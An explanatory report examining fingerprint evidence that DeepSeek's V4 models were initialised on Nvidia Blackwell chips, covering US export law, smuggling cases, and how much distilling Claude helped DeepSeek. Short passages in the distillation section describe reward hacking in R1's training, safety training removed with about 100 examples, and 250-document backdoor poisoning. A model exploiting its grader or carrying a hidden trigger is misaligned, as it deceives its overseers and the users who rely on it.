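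Before training begins, developers set each weight to a number from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is determined by an initial number called the seed. The same seed and settings produce the same numbers each time, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly.

An AI chip fills billions of weights quickly by dividing the job among many parallel workers, called threads. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains the effect by comparing the threads to writers filling a row of boxes. Each writer has a list of numbers, which the seed determines. Writer A's list starts A1, A2, A3, writer B's starts B1, B2, B3, and so on. The writers take turns along the row, each copying the next number from their own list. This is how three writers and four writers would fill the same twelve boxes:

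| Box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three writers | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | A4 | B4 | C4 |
| Four writers | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | D3 |

Only the first three boxes agree. A2 moves from box 4 to box 5, and A3 moves from box 7 to box 9, although writer A's list is the same in both rows. With *T* writers, the *k*-th number on writer *t*'s list goes into box

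$$t + (k-1)T$$

so changing *T* moves every number after the first round. Anyone who knows the lists can look at the finished row and work out how many writers filled it.

On an Nvidia chip, the number of writers depends on the number of processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs). PyTorch, the software DePue examined, uses 2,048 threads per core when the block of weights is large enough.

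| Nvidia chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper: H100 SXM (the server version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell: B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell: GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Under the rule for boxes, an H800 and a B200 given the same seed would generate the same first 270,336 values and then diverge. In a block of 100 million weights, the matching values would make up about 0.3% of the total.

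Chips with the same number of cores leave the same pattern, so the fingerprint cannot distinguish an H800, which a Chinese company could once buy legally, from an H100, which it could not. It also cannot distinguish a B200 from a B300, but this matters less for V4 because all four Blackwell chips in the table need an American licence for export to China.

### Recovering the pattern after training

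Training changes most of a model's weights, so DePue could not simply read the starting values from the published files. But a language model has a row of weights for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and if a word or fragment never appears in the training text, its row can keep its starting values almost exactly. DePue found 445 complete rows like this in V4-Flash.

Other weights change much more, but their final values keep what DePue calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to the starting ones. This is because training adjusts each weight from where it began instead of replacing it with an unrelated number. A faint relationship can still be strong evidence if enough weights share it. If the starting and final values have a correlation of *r* across *n* independent weights, the result stands roughly

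$$z \approx r\sqrt{n}$$

standard deviations, or "sigma", above what unrelated numbers would give. A correlation of only 0.01 would be invisible on a graph, but across 100 million weights it would reach 100 sigma.

*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a way to tell which seed a developer used to train a language model, based on the idea that starting values leave a lasting mark. DePue went further by using the arrangement of the numbers to infer the chip.

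He had to find the seed and the thread count together, because a wrong value for either gives the wrong numbers in most positions. His search covered about 6 trillion combinations. For each model, he chose the combination that best reproduced the surviving pattern, then tested it unchanged on weights he had kept out of the search.

Testing on new weights matters because a search this large is bound to turn up some impressive coincidences. For *N* independent tries with normally distributed scores, the best score that chance alone produces is about

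$$\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

sigma. With *N* at 6 trillion, that gives 7.7, close to DePue's figure of about 8. A combination that won the search by luck would have no advantage on the new weights, whereas the correct combination should match them too.

### The results for V4

The table shows DePue's readings for DeepSeek's three models and how far he could check them.

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
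| Core count | 132 | 148 | 152 |
| Matching Nvidia chips | H100 SXM, H200, H800 | B200, B300 | GB200, GB300 |
| Match confirmed on a physical Blackwell | Not applicable | Yes | No |
| AMD chips excluded | DeepSeek disclosed H800s | Yes | No |

The evidence for Blackwell use is strongest for V4-Flash. *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* (Jones, 2026) reports that DePue ran the recovered settings on a B300, which reproduced all 445 surviving rows bit for bit, while an H100 did not. DePue did not physically test V4-Pro, but he used a rented GB200 to reproduce the pattern of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has the same 152-core layout. This confirms that a GB200 produces that layout, but the evidence that V4-Pro matches it is still purely statistical.

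DePue found Blackwell patterns in six models: the two versions of V4, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ling-3.1-flash from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Each model's strongest result is between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test he reports is 20 sigma. Coincidence is not a realistic explanation for scores this high, even after 6 trillion tries. K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with further training, so the six cases are not completely independent.

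The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia says it used GB200s for one phase of that model's training, and DePue's method finds 152 cores. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If those models are typical, a method that was wrong up to 12% of the time would still have at least a one in twenty chance of getting all of them right.

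DePue's result for V4 is informative partly because his method does not match every recent Chinese model to Blackwell. The newest models he could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. He found no Nvidia fingerprint in LongCat-2.0, which the Chinese company Meituan says it trained entirely on specialised AI chips. The four companies with Blackwell patterns also began showing them at different times. MiniMax's model from April 2026 matches Hopper and its model from June matches Blackwell, while Ant Group's models changed between August and October.

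However, a Hopper reading does not rule out the use of Blackwells, because a developer can continue training an old model on new chips and the older starting values will still show through. This ambiguity does not apply to V4. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that DeepSeek trained the model from scratch instead of continuing from V3, so its fingerprint dates from the beginning of V4's own development.

### Could AMD chips have left the same pattern?

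A very high sigma shows that a model matches a particular layout, but not that only one chip can produce that layout. DePue found another chip that can, the MI300X made by Nvidia's competitor AMD. An operator can configure the MI300X to use only 148 or 152 of its processing units, and DePue confirmed that it then fills the weights in the same order as a Blackwell.

To tell the two apart, he used one of the calculations that produce the starting values. AMD's and Nvidia's chips get identical results for most values, but some differ slightly. In V4-Flash he found 377 values for which the two companies' chips would produce different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none.

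The other 14 values, about 4%, matched neither, perhaps because training had altered them slightly. If V4-Flash had been started on an AMD chip, most of the 377 values should have matched AMD's, but none did. This rules out AMD for V4-Flash about as firmly as this kind of test can.

The same test could not distinguish Blackwell from AMD chips for V4-Pro or the four models from other companies. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them because a laboratory would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on how engineers normally behave, while the V4-Flash result relies on the numbers in the model. That result also makes AMD less likely for V4-Pro, since it shows that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells for one version of V4.

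If DeepSeek used MI300Xs for V4-Pro, the official's claim about Blackwells would be wrong for that model. But that would do little to clear DeepSeek, because the United States also restricts exports of the MI300X to China.

### How many Blackwells would V4 have needed?

The fingerprint does not show how many chips DeepSeek used, because a single Blackwell could generate all of V4's starting values, one block at a time. To estimate the size of the cluster, DePue assumed that each model was trained on the same kind of chip that generated its starting values, then calculated how many chips would be needed.

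The calculation starts with the number of arithmetic operations in the main training phase, which is about six times the number of active weights (the weights that process each token) multiplied by the number of training tokens. The six consists of roughly two operations per weight to process a token and four to work out how to adjust the weight afterwards. V4-Pro has 49 billion active weights and 33 trillion training tokens, so the total is

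$$6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24}$$

operations.

DePue assumed that the chips achieved 35% of their maximum speed, since chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. For a GB200, a suitable maximum is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If training took 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds, the number of chips would be

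$$\frac{9.7 \times 10^{24}}{0.35 \times (2.5 \times 10^{15}) \times (5.18 \times 10^{6})} \approx 2{,}140$$

A 90-day run would need about 1,430 chips. DePue's best estimate is 2,000 to 2,500 chips, which at the same speed would finish in 51 to 64 days. His full range is 750 to 6,000 chips, which would take from nearly six months down to three weeks. These times would change with a different level of efficiency or greater use of compact number formats.

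As a check, DePue applied the same method to V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek had disclosed. This supports the formula well, but V3 was trained on Hopper chips, so the check cannot show how efficiently DeepSeek's engineers used Blackwells.

DePue's best estimate for V4-Flash is 1,000 to 1,500 chips running for six to eight weeks. According to Nvidia, the model has 284 billion weights, of which 13 billion are active. Training it on about 32 trillion tokens would take roughly a quarter as much computation as training V4-Pro. The basic formula then gives only about 600 to 900 chips, so DePue presumably allowed for lower efficiency or extra work. Owen notes that Unemployment Labs says it is not confident in its estimates of chip numbers.

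DePue's estimates weakly corroborate The Information's December 2025 report of "several thousand" Blackwells. His best estimate for V4-Pro is at the low end of that figure, and if DeepSeek trained both versions at the same time, his estimates add up to 3,000 to 4,000 chips, which fits the report well. But his range for V4-Pro alone is wide enough to fit almost any cluster of a few thousand chips, and The Information may have been counting chips that DeepSeek used for experiments or for running its models.

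The chip types fit The Information's account less well. Its sources described smuggled eight-chip servers. Nvidia sells the B200 and B300, which match V4-Flash, in servers of that size. The GB200 and GB300, which match V4-Pro, usually come in much larger systems such as the 72-chip NVL72. The sources may have described only some of DeepSeek's Blackwells, or DeepSeek may have got access to the larger systems another way.

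DePue also estimated the cost of such clusters, using a price of about $70,000 per chip. He based that price on a Wall Street Journal report that 36,000 Blackwells for ByteDance's use in Malaysia would cost more than $2.5 billion. At that price, the 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V4-Pro would cost $140 million to $175 million. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 is not directly comparable, because it covered renting chips rather than buying them. Renting Blackwells for two months would also have cost far less than buying them.

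### Starting a model and training it

The fingerprint shows which kind of chip generated V4's starting values, but DeepSeek could have trained the model on a different kind, or on several kinds. DePue acknowledges that the fingerprint "supports, without proving," the inference that DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells.

The Tom's Hardware headline *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained on Blackwells* blurs that distinction by presenting the inference as the finding. Unemployment Labs invited this reading by describing the six models in its own summary as ones that "read as Blackwell-trained".

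There are good reasons to think that DeepSeek did at least some of V4's training on Blackwells. Developers normally generate a model's starting values at the beginning of a training run, on the machines that will do the training. This takes very little time compared with months of training, so DeepSeek would have had little reason to get scarce, restricted chips just for that. The two versions of V4 also match different Blackwell layouts. If DeepSeek trained neither version on Blackwells, it must have started them on two kinds of Blackwell system and then moved both elsewhere.

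It is harder to tell how much of the training DeepSeek did on Blackwells. One fingerprint may not reveal a model's full history. Most of Kimi K2.7-Code, for example, comes from weights that Moonshot started on Hopper chips, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot evidently used newer hardware to add something to an older model. DePue could detect this because the addition had its own starting values. If a laboratory continues training existing weights on different chips without adding new ones, there are no new starting values to find.

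DeepSeek could therefore have started V4 on Blackwells and used Huawei's processors for later stages, such as reinforcement learning, without leaving a trace that DePue's method would detect. That would fit DeepSeek's reported statement about Ascend and the Wall Street Journal's report that the company used Nvidia's chips for only part of the training. But the fingerprint makes it very unlikely that DeepSeek developed V4 entirely on Huawei's chips.

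It also cannot show where the Blackwells were or whether anyone broke the law in providing them.

### What outsiders can check

DePue's evidence is much easier to test than the other evidence in this dispute, because anyone can download V4's weights. DePue has also published selected rows of weights from five models, including V3, and the code for comparing them. Jones points out that publishing code is not independent replication. Running DePue's code on the rows he selected would show that his calculations are repeatable, but a stronger test would use DeepSeek's original files and separately written software.

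Jones cites PyTorch's warning that the same seed may give different results on different software versions or types of hardware. The B300's exact match is therefore hard to explain as an accident, since so many settings had to be right. The H100's failure to match is less informative by itself, because a difference in software could also have caused it. To show that the core count was responsible, a replication would need to run the same software on both chips.

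Jones had not reproduced the tests when he wrote about them on 14 November, two days after DePue published. It is unclear whether any independent group had reproduced them by early December, or whether DeepSeek or Nvidia had responded to the findings. DeepSeek could answer the findings most directly by releasing the computing records from V4's training, which would show the chips it used at each stage.

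Now that DePue has explained the method, a laboratory could try to hide which chips it used by generating the starting values on an ordinary processor, or by overwriting the unused vocabulary rows before publishing the weights. Overwriting those rows would remove the clearest evidence but leave the faint pattern in the other weights. If a later DeepSeek model has no Blackwell fingerprint, that will be much weaker evidence that it wasn't trained on Blackwell chips than it would have been for V4.

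## Where were the chips, and was US law broken?

Whether anyone broke US law depends on where the chips were, who owned them and how DeepSeek came to use them. The fingerprint in V4's weights cannot show any of these facts. Unemployment Labs notes that nobody has reported a US licence for exporting Blackwells to China. If DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells inside China, somebody almost certainly broke the law to get them there. If the chips were in another country, the answer depends mainly on who owned them.

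Smugglers could have brought the chips to DeepSeek in China. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could have bought them, or DeepSeek could have rented time on them in a foreign company's data centre. All three would leave the same pattern in the model's weights.

### Smuggling chips into China

American export law still applies to a controlled chip after it leaves the United States. A broker who ships a Blackwell from Malaysia to China needs a licence, as the original exporter would, and so does a dealer who transfers one to a new owner inside China.

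Those who could be liable include the front company that gave a false destination, the brokers, and the original seller if it knew of the plan. Violating the Export Control Reform Act, the main US export control law, carries up to 20 years in prison, according to Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*. Only wilful violations can lead to prison, but the Commerce Department can also fine a company that broke the rules by mistake.

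DeepSeek could be liable too, because the export regulations forbid anyone to buy, store or use a controlled item while knowing that it was exported illegally. A claim that its dealers had hidden the chips' origin would be hard to believe if it had received thousands of Blackwells while Washington was publicly refusing to let any into China. Enforcement would be difficult, though, because DeepSeek is in Hangzhou and, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out, selling export-controlled chips is legal in China.

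Smuggling is the only one of the three routes that anyone has specifically accused DeepSeek of using. But everyone who described it to The Information and the Wall Street Journal did so anonymously, and nobody has published an invoice, customs record or serial number that ties a Blackwell chip to DeepSeek.

### What the smuggling cases show

Dennis describes four federal cases, dating from November 2025 to October 2026, in which prosecutors charged eleven people. In each case, prosecutors describe a similar pattern of front companies, false paperwork and intermediaries abroad.

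| Case | Amount | What the amount covers | Chips | Stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of Supermicro, an American server maker | $510 million | Servers that allegedly reached China | B200, H200 | Charges |
| Earthmade Computer, California | $300 million | Full value of the alleged scheme | Servers with restricted Nvidia chips | Charges |
| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million | Chips exported or nearly exported | H100, H200 | Plea deal |
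| Janford Realtor, Florida | $3.89 million | Payments from China | A100; also H200s that agents stopped | Charges |

Epoch AI cites the plea deal for the number of Hao Global's chips believed to have reached China, 1,776. The other amounts are prosecutors' allegations. Dennis adds all four to get roughly $974 million, but that total mixes servers that allegedly arrived, shipments that may have failed, and payments.

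The Supermicro case is the most relevant to V4 because it involves Blackwells and the timing fits. Prosecutors allege that the employees sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, and that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers held about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. On the same assumptions, the servers that allegedly reached China held about 8,000 B200s, several times what V4-Flash would have needed. But none of the four cases appears to name DeepSeek as a buyer.

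Prosecutors see only part of the trade, so Epoch AI estimated the whole of it in two ways:

- **Chips leaving the lawful supply chain.** Epoch AI starts from known cases and discounts them for false or exaggerated allegations. It then scales up for cases that nobody has discovered, with a central assumption that about a quarter come to light.
- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

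Together, these give a central estimate that chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's total. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling escapes notice.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 280,000 physical chips into China in 2025, about half of them Blackwells. DePue's best estimates for the two versions of V4 total 2–3% of those Blackwells. The black market was therefore large enough to supply DeepSeek, though that is not evidence that it did.

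The known cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly 90% of these come from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia and is now under US investigation. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as chips that may have been diverted, and assumes that 80% of them were B200s.

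A gap in an inventory does not show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of Megaspeed's chips reached China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, found that Megaspeed has a complicated ownership structure and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. This is a reason to investigate but not evidence of smuggling.

Epoch AI does not divide its main estimate by transit country. The closest it comes to a figure for diversion through Malaysia is the 50,000 missing chips of Megaspeed, whose data centres are there.

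Nvidia supplied some of Megaspeed's chips, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. On 23 November, Nvidia announced that its board had reinstated him and would complete its investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The board has also formed a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance.

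### Could V4-Pro's chips have come from dismantled servers?

The chips that match V4-Flash are consistent with The Information's account of dismantled eight-chip servers. DePue's best estimate for that model would amount to about 125 to 190 such servers.

V4-Pro is harder to explain this way, because its GB200s or GB300s would usually have come in 72-chip racks with liquid cooling and dense cabling. The chips in DePue's best estimate would fill 28 to 35 racks. Smugglers could take a rack apart too, but rebuilding it would be much more work.

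But at least one whole rack has reached China. In loan documents that companies had filed with Chinese regulators, Bloomberg found that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a 72-chip GB300 rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, or $14 million. The rack was at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*).

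Bloomberg's reporters looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built it. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it first, and it is unclear how the rack reached China. Shuoyao calls its ties to Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

The serial number appeared in documents from November 2026, months after DeepSeek released V4 in April. But a second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had listed a GB200 server at the same site when it took out a loan in late 2025. Some GB200s were therefore apparently in China before V4's release, so V4-Pro's fingerprint does not prove that its chips were abroad. Still, one rack and one server hold far fewer chips than V4-Pro would have needed, and no published evidence connects the Shanghai site to DeepSeek.

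DeepSeek may have had two sources of Blackwells, perhaps smuggled servers for V4-Flash and rented racks for V4-Pro. A single foreign data centre with both kinds of system would explain the fingerprints equally well.

### The data centre in Inner Mongolia

No public evidence of Blackwells in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia has appeared since February. Most of the new information concerns the site that DeepSeek is still building in Ulanqab, about 350 kilometres northwest of Beijing.

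DeepSeek first advertised jobs in Ulanqab in April, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's *DeepSeek擬在內蒙古建大型AI數據中心* (2026). It wanted a senior manager to deliver data centre projects and a senior engineer to keep a data centre running. Xu (2026), who writes a technology newsletter, had assumed until then that DeepSeek's data centres were mainly in Hangzhou or Beijing.

The advertisements give the official's account a little support, because the official had connected DeepSeek with Inner Mongolia about two months earlier. The official may have known about the company's plans there, but could still have been wrong about which chips DeepSeek already had, or have mistaken a future site for a working one.

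Reports about the site's equipment do not mention Blackwells. In July it was unclear which chips DeepSeek would use, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), which summarised Bloomberg's reporting. By September DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). It intended to answer users' requests with them and had no plans to use them to train models. They would fill only part of the site, so DeepSeek could still install other chips there.

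Satellite images have not settled the matter either. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a large working data centre in the same area, but estimates that it contains Huawei chips and that ByteDance may be the user. The method estimates electricity use from visible cooling equipment, which works best for very large sites such as this one, whose computers can draw 221 megawatts. Thirty-five Blackwell racks, at roughly 120 kilowatts each, would draw about 4 megawatts, so DeepSeek could have kept V4-Pro's whole cluster inside someone else's building without any visible sign. The lack of satellite evidence is therefore only weak evidence against the official's claim.

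A rented building would also explain how DeepSeek could have had chips in Inner Mongolia before finishing its own site. 凤凰网 reports that DeepSeek plans to lease extra capacity from other companies, and that more than a dozen companies plan to build in Ulanqab. But nobody has reported that DeepSeek was already leasing space there when it trained V4.

### Buying through a foreign subsidiary

In June 2026, Trump administration officials were worried that Chinese companies had bought Blackwells through subsidiaries abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). In most countries outside China, a subsidiary of a company such as Alibaba could buy servers containing the chips. Stanciuc traces the loophole to the administration's changes to the export rules in May 2025. On paper, shipments to companies headquartered in China still required a license,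 but the US had not consistently enforced this when the buyer was a subsidiary abroad.

Stanciuc calls these purchases legal, which is doubtful. A sale made without a required licence was illegal even if nobody was enforcing the rule. The exporter would be the most obvious party at fault, along with the subsidiary if it had hidden its Chinese parent. An exporter that knew about the parent could argue that the government's changes had led it to believe no licence was necessary. That would make criminal charges hard to prove, because prosecutors must show a wilful violation, but it might not prevent a fine.

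The administration issued guidance meant to close the gap, but Stanciuc was writing six weeks after DeepSeek released V4. Earlier unlicensed purchases were violations if the guidance merely clarified an existing requirement. But if the May 2025 changes had removed that requirement, the guidance could not make those purchases illegal retroactively.

The subsidiary would need another licence to send the chips on to China, so a lawful purchase could still end in smuggling. If the chips stayed abroad and engineers in China used them over the internet, there would be no second shipment.

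No public evidence shows that a DeepSeek subsidiary bought Blackwells abroad. DeepSeek could also have used chips that belonged to a larger Chinese company. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) note in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that Chinese AI start-ups can rent computing power from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. If one of these companies had Blackwells at a foreign subsidiary, it could have rented them to DeepSeek, but nobody has reported such an arrangement. There is also no published count of the chips that Chinese companies bought through foreign subsidiaries.

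### Renting chips abroad

Renting chips in foreign data centres was the route most likely to be lawful. US rules generally allowed Chinese customers to do this when V4 was in training, as Epoch AI notes. The exceptions were for customers on sanctions lists and for certain end uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

The January 2026 rule on chip licences uses licence conditions to restrict remote access by users in China or with a Chinese parent company, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Those conditions apply to chips that companies export under such licences, so they would not cover a Blackwell that a Malaysian company had already bought without needing a licence.

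If DeepSeek rented Blackwells from a foreign company that had bought them lawfully, probably nobody broke US export law. The data centre's owner could be liable if it lied to get the chips, for example by hiding a Chinese parent or falsely promising not to serve Chinese customers. DeepSeek could also be liable if it knew about the deception or helped with it.

Renting chips abroad leaves less physical evidence than smuggling them because only data has to cross a border. At about four bytes of text per token, V4-Pro's training data would fill roughly 130 terabytes, or six large hard drives, and the finished model would fit on one.

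Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and bring the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the report.

Some of these arrangements are very large. The Blackwells reportedly meant for ByteDance's use in Malaysia would be about 15 times DePue's best estimate for V4-Pro. Officials also took the route seriously, as Michael Kratsios showed when he accused Moonshot of using chips in Thailand. But Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out rented chips, and no comparable estimate exists for them.

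Nobody has identified a foreign data centre that DeepSeek used for V4. Wu and colleagues found no mention of foreign computing services in job postings from DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies, but this is weak evidence, since a company can rent computers abroad without mentioning it in a job posting. Xu considers DeepSeek's expertise in running its own data centres one of its unusual strengths, which gives it less reason to rent than most start-ups have. However, renting abroad would explain V4-Pro's fingerprint without anyone having moved dozens of racks into China.

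The US rules against this kind of remote access came in November 2026, nearly seven months after V4's release, so they do not affect whether DeepSeek could lawfully have rented Blackwells to train the model.

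## How much did DeepSeek gain from American models' answers?

In February Anthropic wrote that the Chinese laboratories' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". This claim was about the laboratories as a group, and Anthropic did not estimate how much DeepSeek or any other laboratory had gained. At the April hearing Mahmood went further, saying that Chinese AI development was "largely founded on" the distillation of leading American models.

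Neither of them measured the effect. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but accepts that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside. The gain probably depends on the skill being copied, the design of the student model and how well the laboratory can use the replies in its own training. Still, DeepSeek has published enough about its models for a rough test.

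### What 150,000 exchanges amount to

Anthropic gave the number of DeepSeek's exchanges but not their length. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, suggested 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. His estimate was for Moonshot's and MiniMax's campaigns, which focused on coding and agents and probably produced long replies. DeepSeek also asked Claude to give grades and reword questions, which can take fewer than 1,000 tokens, so the table starts at 1,000.

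| | 1,000 tokens per exchange | 10,000 | 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 150 million | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Compared with V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens | 0.0005% | 0.005% | 0.011% |
| Compared with Olmo 3's 20 billion fine-tuning tokens | 0.75% | 7.5% | 19% |

Even at 25,000 tokens per exchange, Claude's text would make up about one in every 8,800 tokens of V4-Pro's main training data. If that text helped V4 only by adding to the amount of training text, the effect would be too small to detect.

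But DeepSeek would probably have used the replies later in training, when developers fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set is a fairer comparison for that stage, although Lambert thinks a set ten times larger would be reasonable. In January 2025, DeepSeek used roughly 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models, and the 150,000 exchanges equal about 19% of that number. They would therefore make a modest but usable fine-tuning set if they all contained worked reasoning, but Anthropic's account implies that many did not.

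Lambert concluded in Interconnects that this use of Claude would have a "negligible impact" on V4. He thought a small team had probably run it without the knowledge of most of DeepSeek's training staff. That is a guess, but it fits the small total. He estimated that the other two campaigns together came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. Anthropic's phrase "in significant part" is therefore easier to defend for MiniMax, which accounted for most of those tokens, than for DeepSeek.

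### When a few examples are enough

The number of tokens is a crude measure, because small sets of examples can have large effects. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned an open model from Alibaba on just 1,000 questions, each with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, rose from 26.7% to 50%. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples raised it only to 53.3%, or one more problem. A random 1,000 examples worked much worse than the 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety. By this standard, 150,000 exchanges could be more than enough to have a large effect.

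However, Alibaba's model had already learned a lot of mathematics, and Gemini's examples mainly taught it to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek did not need Claude's answers for that in 2026, since its R1 model had been doing so for a year.

Other experiments with very few examples changed a model's behaviour without making it more capable. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that about 100 examples can remove a model's safety training. Mahmood cites an October 2025 finding that 250 malicious documents could give a model with 13 billion weights a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. The number of documents needed did not grow with model size.

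Of DeepSeek's uses of Claude, rewording politically sensitive questions most resembles these experiments. If DeepSeek wanted to teach V4 to steer conversations away from dissidents and party leaders, a few thousand rewordings would probably have been enough. That would matter to V4's users, but it would not make the model better at mathematics or coding, so it does little to support Anthropic's claim about Chinese advances.

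The best evidence that distillation can transfer ability comes from DeepSeek itself. *DeepSeek-R1* compares two versions of a small Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. The version trained on the 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for the version trained by reinforcement learning alone.

The student in that experiment had a lot to learn from R1, which had about 20 times as many weights. But V4-Pro is larger than R1, and DeepSeek put its reasoning only three to six months behind the best American models. V4-Pro could still learn from Claude where Claude was well ahead, but in fewer areas.

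A stronger model is not always a better teacher. Lambert reports in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that OpenThoughts and Olmo, the leading open projects on reasoning data, have had great difficulty improving their results by switching to the strongest available teachers. A smaller model was often the best teacher. Researchers have also seen a particular teacher's outputs make a student worse. A lab that obtains Claude's replies must therefore run experiments to find out which ones help.

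Distillation can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student were built on different base models, as Claude and V4 were. DeepSeek could therefore probably learn from Claude only what a reader could see in its replies.

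### Claude as a grader

Counting tokens is least useful for grading, because a grade may be only a few characters long. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero almost entirely with pass-or-fail marks from software, which are just as short. R1-Zero was an experimental forerunner of R1 that learned to reason without worked examples. Over 10,400 training steps with 512 answers each (about 5.3 million answers in total), its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

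A set of 150,000 grades is small compared with 5.3 million, but closer to the numbers involved in open-ended tasks, where software cannot check the answer. DeepSeek trained R1's model for grading helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, which required at least 264,000 judgements from V3, at four per pair. At the same rate, 150,000 judgements from Claude would cover 37,500 pairs, more than half of the 66,000. With one judgement per pair, they would cover 150,000 pairs, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used.

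R1's training also shows why DeepSeek might have wanted a better grader. In the second round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used grading models for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. With more steps, R1 risked learning to exploit the grader's weaknesses instead of writing better answers, a problem known as reward hacking. A grader that was harder to fool might have let DeepSeek continue for longer. If each step again used 512 answers, the 400 steps covered about 205,000 answers, not far above the number of exchanges Anthropic counted.

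In Interconnects, Lambert called it extremely unlikely that Claude was grading answers during a live training run, because the requests were spread so widely across accounts. He later added that graders are "messy" and would not help very much. He thought DeepSeek had more likely used the grades to start training its own grading model or to run a small experiment.

Using American models' answers to start off an internal grader would fit what DeepSeek has disclosed about V4. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the company says it dropped the separate grading model. V4 itself scores answers to open-ended questions against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. The distillation Anthropic alleged also involved grading against rubrics. The match is suggestive, but rubrics are common, and DeepSeek attributes the method's success to V4's own reasoning and a "minimal set of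 diverse human annotations".

### What DeepSeek has disclosed about its data

DeepSeek's clearest denial is in *DeepSeek-R1*, which states that the company did not "intentionally" include synthetic data from OpenAI's models in the cooldown, the final phase of the base model's main training. This does not rule out the use of OpenAI models' answers in later fine-tuning, and it does not cover Claude.

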